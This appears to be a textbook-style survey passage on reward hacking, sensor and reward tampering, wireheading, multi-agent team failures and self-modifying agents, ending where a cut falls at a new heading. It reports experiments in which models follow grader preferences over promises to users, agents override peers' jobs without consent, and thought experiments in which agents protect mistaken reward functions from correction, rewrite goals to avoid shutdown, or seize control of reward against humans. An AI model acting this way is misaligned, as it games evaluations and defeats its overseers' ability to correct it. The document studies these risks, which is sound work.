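In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that a policy trained by selecting for reward need not have reward as its goal. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce such agents, because reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. If a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and pick it up. The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes, but training has never strengthened any tendency to go after the button.

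Turner also answers the argument that selecting for reward produces agents that pursue reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people don't make fitness their main goal. In training, reward always comes together with other things. If the agent receives reward exactly when it reaches a certain place, and that place holds the only red object, then selecting for reward selects just as strongly for reaching the place and for reaching red objects. Training scores can't show which of these the policy pursues. Theorems that guarantee an optimal policy require the agent to try options that no sensible real-world agent would try.

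If Turner is right, a utility node labelled "reward" can be correct for the training process and wrong for the policy. An analyst who moves the boundary from the training process to the policy therefore has to establish the policy's goal separately.

In 2023, Turner added a note restricting the objection to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy towards actions that earned more reward without building an explicit model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong, cites the pseudonymous writer Gwern for the opposing view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The objection may not hold even for model-free methods, because they can produce a network that has learned to plan, and nothing about the training method rules out that the network plans to get reward.

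Language models weaken another part of the case. The 2022 essay assumed that an agent early in training would have no concept of reward for training to strengthen, but a language model learns about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. Turner accepts this in a later essay, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, and now considers reward optimisation more likely than before. But Turner distinguishes reward optimisation from specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended solution, such as writing the expected test answers into its code. Turner classes nearly all the cheating observed in language models as specification gaming, and cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model almost never rewrote its own reward function. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a true reward optimiser.

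*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence from an experiment that resembles the causal test for agency. The experiment measures how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. The researchers train two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set implies that the grader prefers a certain behaviour and that the company's leadership prefers the opposite. The other set reverses these preferences. The documents alter the copies' beliefs without rewarding either copy for any behaviour, so a difference in how the copies then behave shows whose preferences the model follows.

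Højmark and colleagues, of OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, applied this to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the job. An earlier snapshot broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late snapshot the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the snapshots also increasingly favoured the grader's preferences on matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. The results changed much less when neither of the competing preferences belonged to the grader.

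This result is consistent with Turner's narrow claim. The snapshots adapted to what they believed the grader would approve of, but in the promise task they did so by completing a task. The study also doesn't distinguish models that value approval for its own sake from those that use it for something else. But the result does undermine the reassurance people might take from the claim, because by late in the run the policy itself had come to track the scoring process and would break a promise to satisfy it. Højmark and colleagues also measured a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

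OpenAI's page on the study cites reports that training snapshots of other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, reasoned about graders without special prompting. Reading such reasoning is a poor measure, since a model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down. Asking the model to choose between a stated grader and a user is also unreliable, because the model may recognise the test. GPT-5.5 did so in one such set-up and gave the answer that favoured the user.

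### One agent or a team

Developers usually test a language model alone with one user, but many now deploy teams of several copies that divide up the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements on tasks that set safety against a business goal. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which raised the average cost to $1,445. The budget covered treatment for only 14, or half of the cases, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

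The single agent did all the work itself. The team had a project manager, who split the task into eight parts, and eight coders, who each took one part and couldn't message one another. Every member ran on the same model. In a second task with the same structure, the agents built a news recommender that had to keep misinformation out of its top 50 articles while attracting as many views as possible. Srinivasan and colleagues tested five Anthropic models and ran most combinations of model and arrangement about 30 times. The table shows how many percentage points lower the team's average safety score was than the single agent's. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught in the first task and the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation in the second.

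| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the smallest gap on the recommender and the largest on the sepsis program. A developer who had tested it only on the recommender would have expected almost no gap on the sepsis program.

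To find out why teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to check the transcripts for whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. Teams did all three less often. Their members tended to keep to their own parts, and some who noticed a problem ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. On the sepsis task, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on average across the models. Adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing reduced the difference to 4 points, but these behaviours were not randomly assigned, so this doesn't prove that they caused the gap. On the recommender task, they accounted for only about a sixth of the gap, and that share was not statistically significant.

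Telling agents to review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task. The most reliable change was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and to make one coder the safety lead, who was responsible for the whole program and could edit any file. This raised the team's score on the sepsis task by 32 points, to above the single agent's score. On the recommender, it recovered about 9 of the 12 points that teams had lost on average.

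The manager's division of the work is a boundary in the design that determines which outcomes each of the eight coders is responsible for. None of them is responsible for the safety of the finished program. Adding a safety lead works by changing that boundary so that one member is. An analyst who treated the nine agents as one because they shared a goal and a model would have missed this division of responsibility. Treating an actor and a critic as one agent gives the right answer because their learning rules make them adapt to each other, but the agents in these teams had no comparable connection.

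Many agents that interact don't share a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each served a different user but drew on a common resource. They wrote 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers with a joint computing budget, programmers waiting to merge code before a deadline, patients booking into a full clinic, and groups placing a joint order or booking. In each scenario they compared two arrangements: a team of agents that could message each other, and a single coordinator agent that served everyone.

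The coordinator did better in every setting. With the shared computing budget, teams running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result and the coordinator achieved 64%. With Claude Sonnet 5, teams achieved 12% and the coordinator 32%. The gap was smaller in the code-merging setting, where teams running Opus 5 achieved 81% and the coordinator 92%. In the group orders and bookings, the coordinator met one user's explicit request about twice as often as the teams. Nine of those requests concerned safety, such as eating early because of a medication schedule, and the coordinator did better on these too.

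Part of the coordinator's advantage is that it receives everyone's information directly. In the clinic, GPT-5.6-sol teams succeeded 93% of the time when each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, close to the coordinator's 97%. When the facts arrived over several calls, the teams' success rate fell to 57%, while the coordinator's was still 93%. But missing information doesn't explain every failure. When Opus 5 teams failed to book an urgent patient whose facts arrived over several calls, the agent responsible had all the facts by its last action in 57% of cases. In the group orders, someone had almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent had not read the message when it placed the order.

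Several of these failures cannot appear in a test of one agent. As computing teams grew from four members to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. In the group orders, 65–77% of team runs, depending on the model, included an edit that went against the user's request. A coordinator has no peers whose work it could override, so testing it would not show how the same model treats peers.

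Paliskara and colleagues found a remedy for each setting, but none that worked in all of them. Adding a team lead improved results in the computing budget setting. In the group orders, letting only a lead check out did no better than rerunning the failed cases. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed Opus 5 cases, compared with 46% for a plain rerun. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. Teams therefore don't always do worse than a single agent, but when agents belong to unrelated users, there may be nobody with the authority to appoint a lead or set the rules.

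A safety test on a single model supports a conclusion about that model working alone. To draw a conclusion about a team, developers would have to test the team as they intend to deploy it, with the same roles, channels and permissions. They would also have to repeat the test on several tasks, since the sepsis and recommender gaps did not predict each other. A bad result for the team also calls for a different diagnosis from a bad result for the model. On the sepsis task, the same weights produced a dangerous program in a team and a much safer one alone, and Srinivasan and colleagues closed the gap without retraining, by changing who was responsible for what.

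## Whether sensors belong to the agent or to the world

Reinforcement learning researchers usually count a robot's sensors as part of its environment. But many models fix in advance how the agent's observations depend on the world, so no action can change that relationship. An analyst who uses such a model can't find out whether the agent would interfere with its sensors.

Suppose a cleaning robot has ten minutes in a dirty room. It earns 1 point for each minute its dirt sensor reads "clean" and loses 0.5 points for the energy used in each minute of work. Cleaning the floor takes four minutes. Covering the sensor with a cloth takes one minute and makes it read "clean" for the remaining nine. Cleaning therefore scores 6 − 2 = 4 points, and covering the sensor scores 9 − 0.5 = 8.5.

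If the analyst defines the state as the sensor reading, the model is an MDP with two states, "dirty" and "clean". Cleaning the floor and covering the sensor with a cloth both lead to "clean", but covering gets there sooner and with less effort. Covering therefore counts as the better plan, because the model doesn't distinguish a clean floor from a covered sensor. In a POMDP, the hidden state can include the dirt on the floor and the position of the cloth. The two plans then end in different states, one with a clean floor and the other with a dirty floor and a covered sensor.

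Adding these variables corrects the description, but the robot still covers the sensor as long as its reward comes from the reading. To change its behaviour, the designers have to base the reward on something else. They can't base it on the true state of the floor, but they may be able to use the robot's belief, meaning the probability it assigns to the floor being clean.

| Reward per minute | Cleaning | Covering | Best plan |
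|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the sensor reads "clean" | 4 | 8.5 | Cover |
| 1 if the floor is clean | 4 | −0.5 | Clean |
| Belief that the floor is clean, with the cloth in the robot's world model | 4 | −0.5 | Clean |
| Belief that the floor is clean, with a world model in which the sensor is always accurate | 4 | 8.5 | Cover |

The last two rows assume that the robot starts certain that the floor is dirty. If its world model includes the cloth, it attributes the new reading to the cloth and still believes that the floor is dirty. If its model treats the sensor as always accurate, it must conclude that the cloth cleaned the floor. Rewarding beliefs therefore helps only if the robot's model treats the sensor as part of the world that its actions can change.

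### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, consider the extreme case of sensor tampering, in which an agent has full control over its inputs. They split the environment into two parts. The inner environment represents the ordinary world and produces an observation. A "delusion box" applies a function to that observation and passes the result to the agent. Each of the agent's actions combines a move in the inner environment with a program for the box to run. At first, the box passes observations on unchanged.

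Ring and Orseau compare four variants of the idealised learner AIXI, which differ in what they maximise. They assume that each agent has explored enough to assign a high probability, p, to the existence of the box. At this stage, they also assume that nothing can damage the agent.

A reinforcement-learning agent maximises the reward it observes. If it has a box that can alter its observations, it can program the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and let r̄ be its expected reward per step if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Not using it is worth at most pr̄ + (1 − p), which assumes full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box if p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is two-thirds when r̄ is 0.5.

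The goal-seeking agent receives utility once, when its observations match a fixed description of the goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. Suppose reaching the goal without the box takes ten steps, but a sequence of three observations would also match the description. The box can supply those three observations directly, so the agent uses it if the probability p that this works exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1/128.

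A prediction-seeking agent earns utility for each observation it predicts correctly. It too uses the box, because it can program the box to produce only zeros and then predict every observation correctly, whereas the inner environment may surprise it.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. Since it wrote the program in the box, it learns nothing about the inner environment from the output. Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal version of this agent will not use the box consistently. Its utility also depends on observations, but it gains only from observations it could not have written for itself.

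Ring and Orseau present these results as statements with supporting arguments, not as theorems. They also note that the reinforcement-learning agent needs to falsify only its reward, so it can still observe the rest of the world and reason about it. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world.

Africa and Ting (2025) prove a similar result for POMDPs in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* They assume that one action always produces an observation worth the maximum reward of 1, whatever the state, and that honest actions bring an expected reward of at most r, which is below 1. The tampering action is then better than any honest action by at least 1 − r. An honest action loses at least that much immediately, and the agent can't make up the loss later because tampering already earns the maximum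 reward at every step. The condition on honest actions is demanding. The cleaning robot doesn't meet it, because an uncovered sensor also gives full reward once the floor is clean. The robot covers the sensor only because cleaning is slower and takes more effort.

Africa and Ting also trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news. In one condition, each model graded its own answers and received the grade as its reward. In another, it still graded itself, but its reward came from an external measure of accuracy. When Llama's own grades set its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. A version that received external rewards and gave no grades reached an accuracy of about 0.20. The average grade for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade set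 the reward, and by about 0.55 when it did not. Much of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and the link to reward added the rest. Because the model could tamper with its reward just by writing down a high grade, the experiment doesn't show whether a model would discover a less obvious way to mislead its evaluator.

### Tampering with what the reward function sees

In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can corrupt a reward. It can alter the program that computes the reward, or it can feed that program misleading information. They call the second tampering with the inputs of the reward function, and the cleaning robot's cloth is an example.

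To represent it, they add a variable Θᴼ to the POMDP. This variable describes how the features of the world that matter for the task appear in the observation, so that

Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θᴼₜ).

Actions can affect Θᴼ, which affects the next observation and, through it, the reward. The influence diagram therefore has a directed path from the decision through Θᴼ to utility, so the graphical criterion can't rule out an incentive to tamper. If the analyst models the same machine with Θᴼ as a constant, the path disappears and the criterion rules out that incentive.

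In one example, an agent moves around a grid and sees only four squares at a time. Its reward is the number of diamonds it currently sees in a goal area. It can visit a certain square to add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by filling all four visible squares with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

An agent that turns its head changes what its camera shows, so not every change to an observation can count as tampering. Everitt and colleagues count a change as tampering only if it takes the relationship between the task and the observation outside the range the designers intended. They define that relationship by the features relevant to the task. If an agent holds a photograph of a diamond in front of its camera, the camera still accurately shows what is in front of it, and the photograph counts as tampering only because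 the designers care about diamonds.

When the agent and the reward function share a camera, the agent has less incentive to tamper with it, because tampering may destroy information the agent needs. With separate cameras, the agent can tamper with the reward function's camera without losing that information, so the incentive is stronger. Interference with observations is not always harmful, however. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies an assistant that shares a human's goal and can hide things from her. The assistant sometimes hides things to communicate something only it knows, even though this destroys other useful information.

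One remedy is to give the reward function the full history of actions and observations, so that it can detect the visit to the square with the fake diamonds. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable reward function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, because the function can reward the agent only for following that policy. In the grid, it would reward one step up, then steps to the right, then stopping. But designers who knew the policy well enough to write this reward function could usually program the policy directly.

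### Rewarding beliefs instead of observations

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes a more practical remedy. The agent first finds the program q that best explains its history h of actions and observations, with a preference for short programs. It then calculates utility from the variables inside that program. Since it can't be sure of their values, it averages over every possible sequence z of the program's internal states:

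u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z).

In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent's sensor shows a bit in the environment that takes a new random value every four steps. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the current bit. If it watches the bit, it can predict three steps out of four with certainty and has to guess the fourth, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it replaces its observations with invented ones, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5. The agent leaves its sensor alone because its utility depends on the bit itself, and it needs the sensor to track the bit.

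Hibbard shows this for two examples but doesn't prove it for a general class of agents. The designers also have to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model, and the description must then match something in that model. A description such as "John Smith is healthy" is useless if the model contains nothing that corresponds to John Smith or to health. In a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict everything without its sensors, so it no longer has this reason to protect them.

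Bayes' rule supplies another reason why rewarding beliefs can work. If the cleaning robot's probability that the floor is clean is b, then after a reading o it becomes

b′ = P(o | clean) b / [P(o | clean) b + P(o | dirty)(1 − b)].

A covered sensor reads "clean" with probability 1 in either case, so b′ = b. For any sensor, the average of b′ over the possible readings equals b. A robot with a correct model therefore can't expect to raise its belief just by changing what its sensor shows.

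This protection depends on how the reward function uses the belief. Suppose the robot thinks the floor is clean with probability 0.6, has no time left to clean, and earns 1 point if its final belief is above 0.5. If it covers the sensor, its belief stays at 0.6 and it is certain to earn the point. If it takes an accurate reading, it finds dirt with probability 0.4 and earns nothing, so its expected reward is 0.6. It therefore does better by covering the sensor, even though its model is correct.

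Everitt and colleagues accept Hibbard's remedy provided that the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly, the observations sometimes reveal progress on the task, and the relationship between beliefs and their encoding stays stable. One model might store 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained one stores it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the earlier model would then encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that anticipated this might try to prevent the retraining. Everitt and colleagues remove that incentive by having the agent plan as though its current model will choose all its future actions. Their result also requires the reward function to stay fixed and the model to affect the world only through the agent's actions.

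AI safety researcher Michael Cohen objects in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* that this remedy requires designers to write a perfect world model by hand. Everitt and colleagues, however, allow the agent to learn its model, so the practical disagreement is over whether anyone can write a reward function that reliably extracts the information it needs from a learned model.

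### Would an advanced agent take control of its reward?

If designers can't specify a goal in terms of a learned model, they might let the agent infer the goal from its rewards. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proposes this, assuming that rewards match the true utility function wherever the sensors work correctly. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that no observation can rule out the reward signal itself as the goal, and that an advanced agent would therefore seize control of the signal.

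Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as reward. Two models fit all the agent's past rewards. In what Cohen calls the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box, and in what he calls the proximal model, it equals the number the camera records. If the agent puts a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera, its reward matches the number on the paper, and it discards the distal model. The conclusion that the agent would run this test and then secure the camera against all interference rests on six premises.

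The argument starts from the premise that a sufficiently advanced agent will form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. Critics object that trained policies need not pursue reward. Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each, and can do well only by treating the score as evidence of what it should do. The example is persuasive for agents that must learn their goals as they work. But Cohen concedes that a chess program could earn superhuman reward while trying only to win at chess.

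An agent that forms both hypotheses will test them only if it also weighs the value of information rationally. The pessimistic agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), which Cohen helped to design, would not run the test, because it judges a plan by the worst outcome among the world models it considers plausible. If the proximal model values covering the camera at 1 and the distal model values it at 0.1, the agent values it at 0.1 and has little reason to try it. Agents that stay close to imitating people may also avoid the test. In the essay, Cohen gives a deliberately optimistic estimate of a 40% chance that at least 40% of very advanced agents would not weigh the value of information rationally.

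The argument also assumes that the agent does not start out heavily biased against the proximal model. Cohen expects this premise to fail for an agent that has only ever seen chessboards, because "reward comes from winning" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that simulates chess. An agent that works in the real world already has to understand cameras and computers, so the proximal model adds little complexity. Designers could try to rule that model out by covering the camera during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as invalid, but "reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button" would fit that evidence too. Cohen thinks it is worth investigating whether enough such complications might still make the proximal model too elaborate for the agent to consider.

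Even an agent that considers both models plausible will test them only if it can do so without sacrificing much reward. For a myopic agent, which cares only about the next few rewards, an experiment uses up much of the time it cares about. An agent that no longer sees its rewards can't run the test at all, and Cohen admits that the 2022 paper should have stated this condition separately. Such an agent would act on a weighted average of the two models. It might put a 1 in front of the camera and guard it, while also trying to raise the number on the box. Preventing the test would therefore not stop the agent from tampering, though the agent would also keep the intended goal.

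Taking lasting control of the reward also has to be feasible. Cohen assumes that an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably achieve anything that no conceivable theoretical argument rules out. This is a weak inference, since people may fail to find an impossibility proof for something that is impossible. Cohen also describes a design to which the assumption might not apply, in which the agent and its human operator stay sealed in a room until the task ends. Cohen doubts that many developers would accept this inconvenience without regulation.

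The last premise is that a sufficiently advanced agent will beat a weaker one at any game it can win. Here the agent and people compete for resources. The agent can always use more energy to make its reward slightly safer, while people need some of that energy to grow food. People might defend themselves with other advanced AI systems, but Cohen replies that these would let the agent take over if it offered to secure their rewards too. That reply depends on the defenders also wanting to control their rewards. A defender that judged plans the way the pessimistic agent does might see little value in the offer.

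## Whether the reward function and later versions belong to the agent

An agent that leaves its sensors alone may still be able to change the program that turns their readings into a score. It may also be able to change itself, so that a later version pursues a different goal. Whether it has a reason to do either depends on which reward function it uses to judge its plans, and on whether it treats its later versions as itself or as other agents when it plans.

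### Why a standard MDP cannot express tampering

In a plain MDP, rewriting the news assistant's click counter to report endless clicks would count as success, because the reward function defines the task. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues point out that to call this "tampering", the analyst must specify two things an MDP leaves out, which are the part of the environment that serves as the reward function and the conditions under which the designers expect that function to match the one they intended.

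Everitt and colleagues add both to the model. They write R(S; Θ) for the reward in state S when the parameters Θ determine the scoring. Θ* stands for the intended reward function, and Θₜ for the implemented one at time t. The agent receives R(Sₜ; Θₜ), while the designers care about R(Sₜ; Θ*). A new probability rule,

P(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ, Θ*, Sₜ, Aₜ),

describes how the implemented function changes from one step to the next, whether through the agent's interference or the user's corrections. The designers' conditions are a set of permitted combinations of state and action. An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by breaking one of these conditions.

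This definition covers an agent that forges a software update to its own scoring program, or one that hides from the engineer who has come to repair it. It doesn't cover an agent that finds a loophole in a reward function but doesn't change the function.

The designers want the agent to earn reward by improving the state of the world, along the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂. The new variable adds the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂. As with the sensors, this means the graphical criterion can no longer rule out an incentive to tamper. Adding a penalty for tampering to the reward function doesn't generally remove the incentive, because the penalty no longer applies once the agent has replaced the function.

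### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid in which an agent can push two rocks and one diamond into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

Rₜ = Θ_diamond,t × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock,t × (rocks in the goal area).

Each parameter is either +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly gives +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent crosses the user's square, the user corrects both parameters. The grid also has a tile for each parameter, and stepping on a tile flips that parameter's sign. The designers require that the agent not walk around the user or step on either tile.

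To compare plans, suppose that whatever the agent gathers stays in the goal area for ten steps, and ignore any reward before then.

| Plan | Reward received | Score under the initial function | Score under the intended function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user and gather both rocks | 20 | 20 | −20 |
| Cross the user's square and gather the diamond | 10 | −10 | 10 |
| Set both parameters to +1 and gather everything | 30 | 10 | −10 |

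A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises the total reward it receives, Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), which scores each step with the reward function in force at that step. It therefore flips the diamond parameter, gathers everything and receives a total reward of 30.

Everitt and colleagues trace an alternative to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 designed an agent that could rewrite any part of its own code. When such an agent chooses an action at time k, it scores the whole future by the function in force at that moment:

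Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ), summed over the steps after k.

The agent can't influence Θₖ, because that function is already in place when it chooses. Rewriting the parameters therefore no longer raises its score directly. But its objective changes whenever the reward function does. It might push rocks into the goal area for several steps and then, after a correction, push them out again. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways for the agent to handle this inconsistency when planning.

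The agent can treat its later versions as separate decision-makers, each of which will follow the reward function in force at the time. It predicts what they will gather and scores the result under the initial function. If the function is unchanged, they will gather rocks, which scores 20. If the user corrects it, they will gather the diamond, which scores −10. If both parameters become +1, they will gather everything, which scores 10. The agent therefore walks around the user, stays off the tiles and gathers rocks. It has no reason to make its reward easier to earn, but it now has a reason to protect a mistaken reward function from correction.

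Alternatively, the agent can plan as though it will choose all the later actions itself, using its present reward function throughout. It then calculates that it will gather the rocks and score 20 whether or not it meets the user, so it has no reason to make a detour. It crosses the user's square, the user corrects the parameters, and the agent recalculates and gathers the diamond. The original plan did not account for the correction, which is why it predicted the wrong outcome and why the user was able to correct the agent.

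These two agents face the same grid and start with the same reward function. The boundary between the agent and its later versions is part of their design, and moving it changes the score under the intended reward function from −20 to 10. But the agent that gathers the diamond is only indifferent to correction. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would gather rocks. If a parameter tile lay on its shortest route, it would have no reason to avoid the tile.

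Everitt and colleagues therefore recommend different designs for different purposes. An agent that protects its reward function is useful when the function is right and the main danger is accidental corruption. If the designers expect to correct the function, an agent that ignores future changes to it is better. Everitt and colleagues also suggest that common learning algorithms may already differ in this way. Some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may protect the function, while Q-learning, which learns as if the agent will take the best available action next, may ignore changes to it.

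### When the reward function affects the world

These conclusions depend on assumptions that appear in the influence diagram as missing arrows. The reward function must be private (it affects the world only through the agent's actions) and state-based (it scores the state of the world, not the reward function in force). For the agent that plans around its later versions, it must also be uninformative (it carries no information about how the world will behave). The agent that ignores future changes doesn't need this third assumption, because it plans as though it will never see a later reward function.

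The reward function is no longer uninformative if changes to it can teach the agent something. For example, an agent might alter its reward function to see how the user reacts, because the reaction could reveal a useful fact about the world. Such an agent has a reason to tamper with the function even though it judges every outcome by its current one.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes cases, taken from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, in which the other assumptions fail. An agent may have a preference about the form of its own utility function, in which case the function is not state-based. For instance, if the function rewards simplicity, the agent has a reason to simplify it. The function may also take up so much storage that the agent would do better to shrink it and use the space for something else. Privacy fails here because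 the function occupies part of the world the agent is trying to improve.

An agent's utility function also stops being private when others can read it. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI system that cares only about making paperclips and whose programmers are considering turning it off. The programmers wouldn't trust a promise to look after their interests, because they know a later version of the system would break it once out of danger. The system therefore rewrites its utility function to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips. Suppose it has a 10% chance of surviving unchanged, in which case it would make 1,000 paperclips, and a 90% chance of surviving if it makes the change, in which case it would make 500. Judged by its original function, the change is better because it yields an expected 450 paperclips instead of 100.

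Miller and colleagues argue that an agent benefits from a change like this only if it cares how others will treat it and those others can observe at least part of its utility function. If they couldn't, the agent could claim to have changed and keep its old goal. In the story, the agent considers doing so but decides that the programmers would probably catch it. The story is a thought experiment and gives no estimate of how often real systems would meet these conditions. It does show that an agent can judge the future entirely by its present goal and still have a reason to give that goal up.

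### Omohundro's argument and three self-modifying agents

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. An agent is more likely to achieve its current goal if its later versions share that goal, so a change of goal is usually a loss by its present standards. Omohundro calls this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it.

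*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines when the argument holds. In the paper's model, each action combines a move in the outside world with a choice of the agent's next policy or next utility function. The agent can make any modification at any time. This exaggerates what real systems can do, but a proof that such an agent will make no harmful change also covers agents with fewer opportunities to modify themselves.

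"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" defines three agents. The hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have then. The ignorant agent uses its current utility function and assumes that its current policy will choose all later actions. The realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it predicts later actions from the policy it would have after any self-modification.

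In one of their examples, an agent plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it submit a command that makes its utility function always return 1, the maximum. Suppose the agent earns an average of 0.5 per move when it tries to win, and its discount factor is 0.9. Playing normally is then worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. After the rewrite, every move gets the same utility, so the agent has no reason to prefer good moves, and the original function would give its moves an average of only 0.1.

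| Agent | Utility function used to score the future | Value of playing on unchanged | Value of rewriting the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Whichever is in force later | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Present | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Present | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent expects to score 1 at every step if it rewrites the function, for a discounted total of 10, so it does. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing well either way, so it is indifferent. The realistic agent expects rewriting to earn it 0.5 for the present move and 0.1 for each later one, for a discounted total of 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.4, so it leaves the function alone.

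Omohundro's argument therefore assumes a boundary that puts the present utility function inside the agent, where it evaluates every outcome, and later versions of the agent outside, as parts of the future that the agent can influence. The hedonistic agent has no drive to preserve its goal because it lets later versions judge outcomes, and the ignorant agent has none because it treats later versions as itself. The argument doesn't apply in a model where no action can affect the agent, because there is no modification to resist.

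Everitt, Filan and colleagues note that agents built on a dualistic model are typically ignorant. But an agent could also know that it can modify itself and still maximise the ignorant objective. Designers can therefore build in this kind of ignorance deliberately through their choice of what the agent optimises, without having to give it a false belief.

The hedonistic, realistic and ignorant agents closely match the three agents in the rocks-and-diamonds grid, which respectively rewrite their rewards, protect them and accept correction. The ignorant agent is a hazard in the 2016 paper because it may damage itself by accident, but its counterpart is the safest of the three in the grid. This is because the agents start with different goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues measure performance by the initial utility function and assume that it captures what the designers want, so indifference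 to change is dangerous. In the grid, the initial reward function is wrong, so that indifference is useful.

For the realistic agent, they prove that if the initial policy is optimal, every policy the agent later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Hibbard proved a weaker result in 2012 by assuming that an agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. This assumption matters because it would also stop an ignorant agent, which is indifferent to modifying itself, from doing so. Hibbard also assumed that the environment could neither read nor write the agent's program, which excludes both the worried programmers and anyone who might corrupt the code.

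The realistic agent's stability becomes a problem if its designers got the goal wrong, because the agent will resist their attempts to correct the goal. It may also modify itself so that it no longer learns. If its utility function is meant to change as it learns more about what people value, each change counts as a loss under its current function. Similarly, it may stop exploring unfamiliar options if exploration lowers its expected utility.

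### The reward function that would have been

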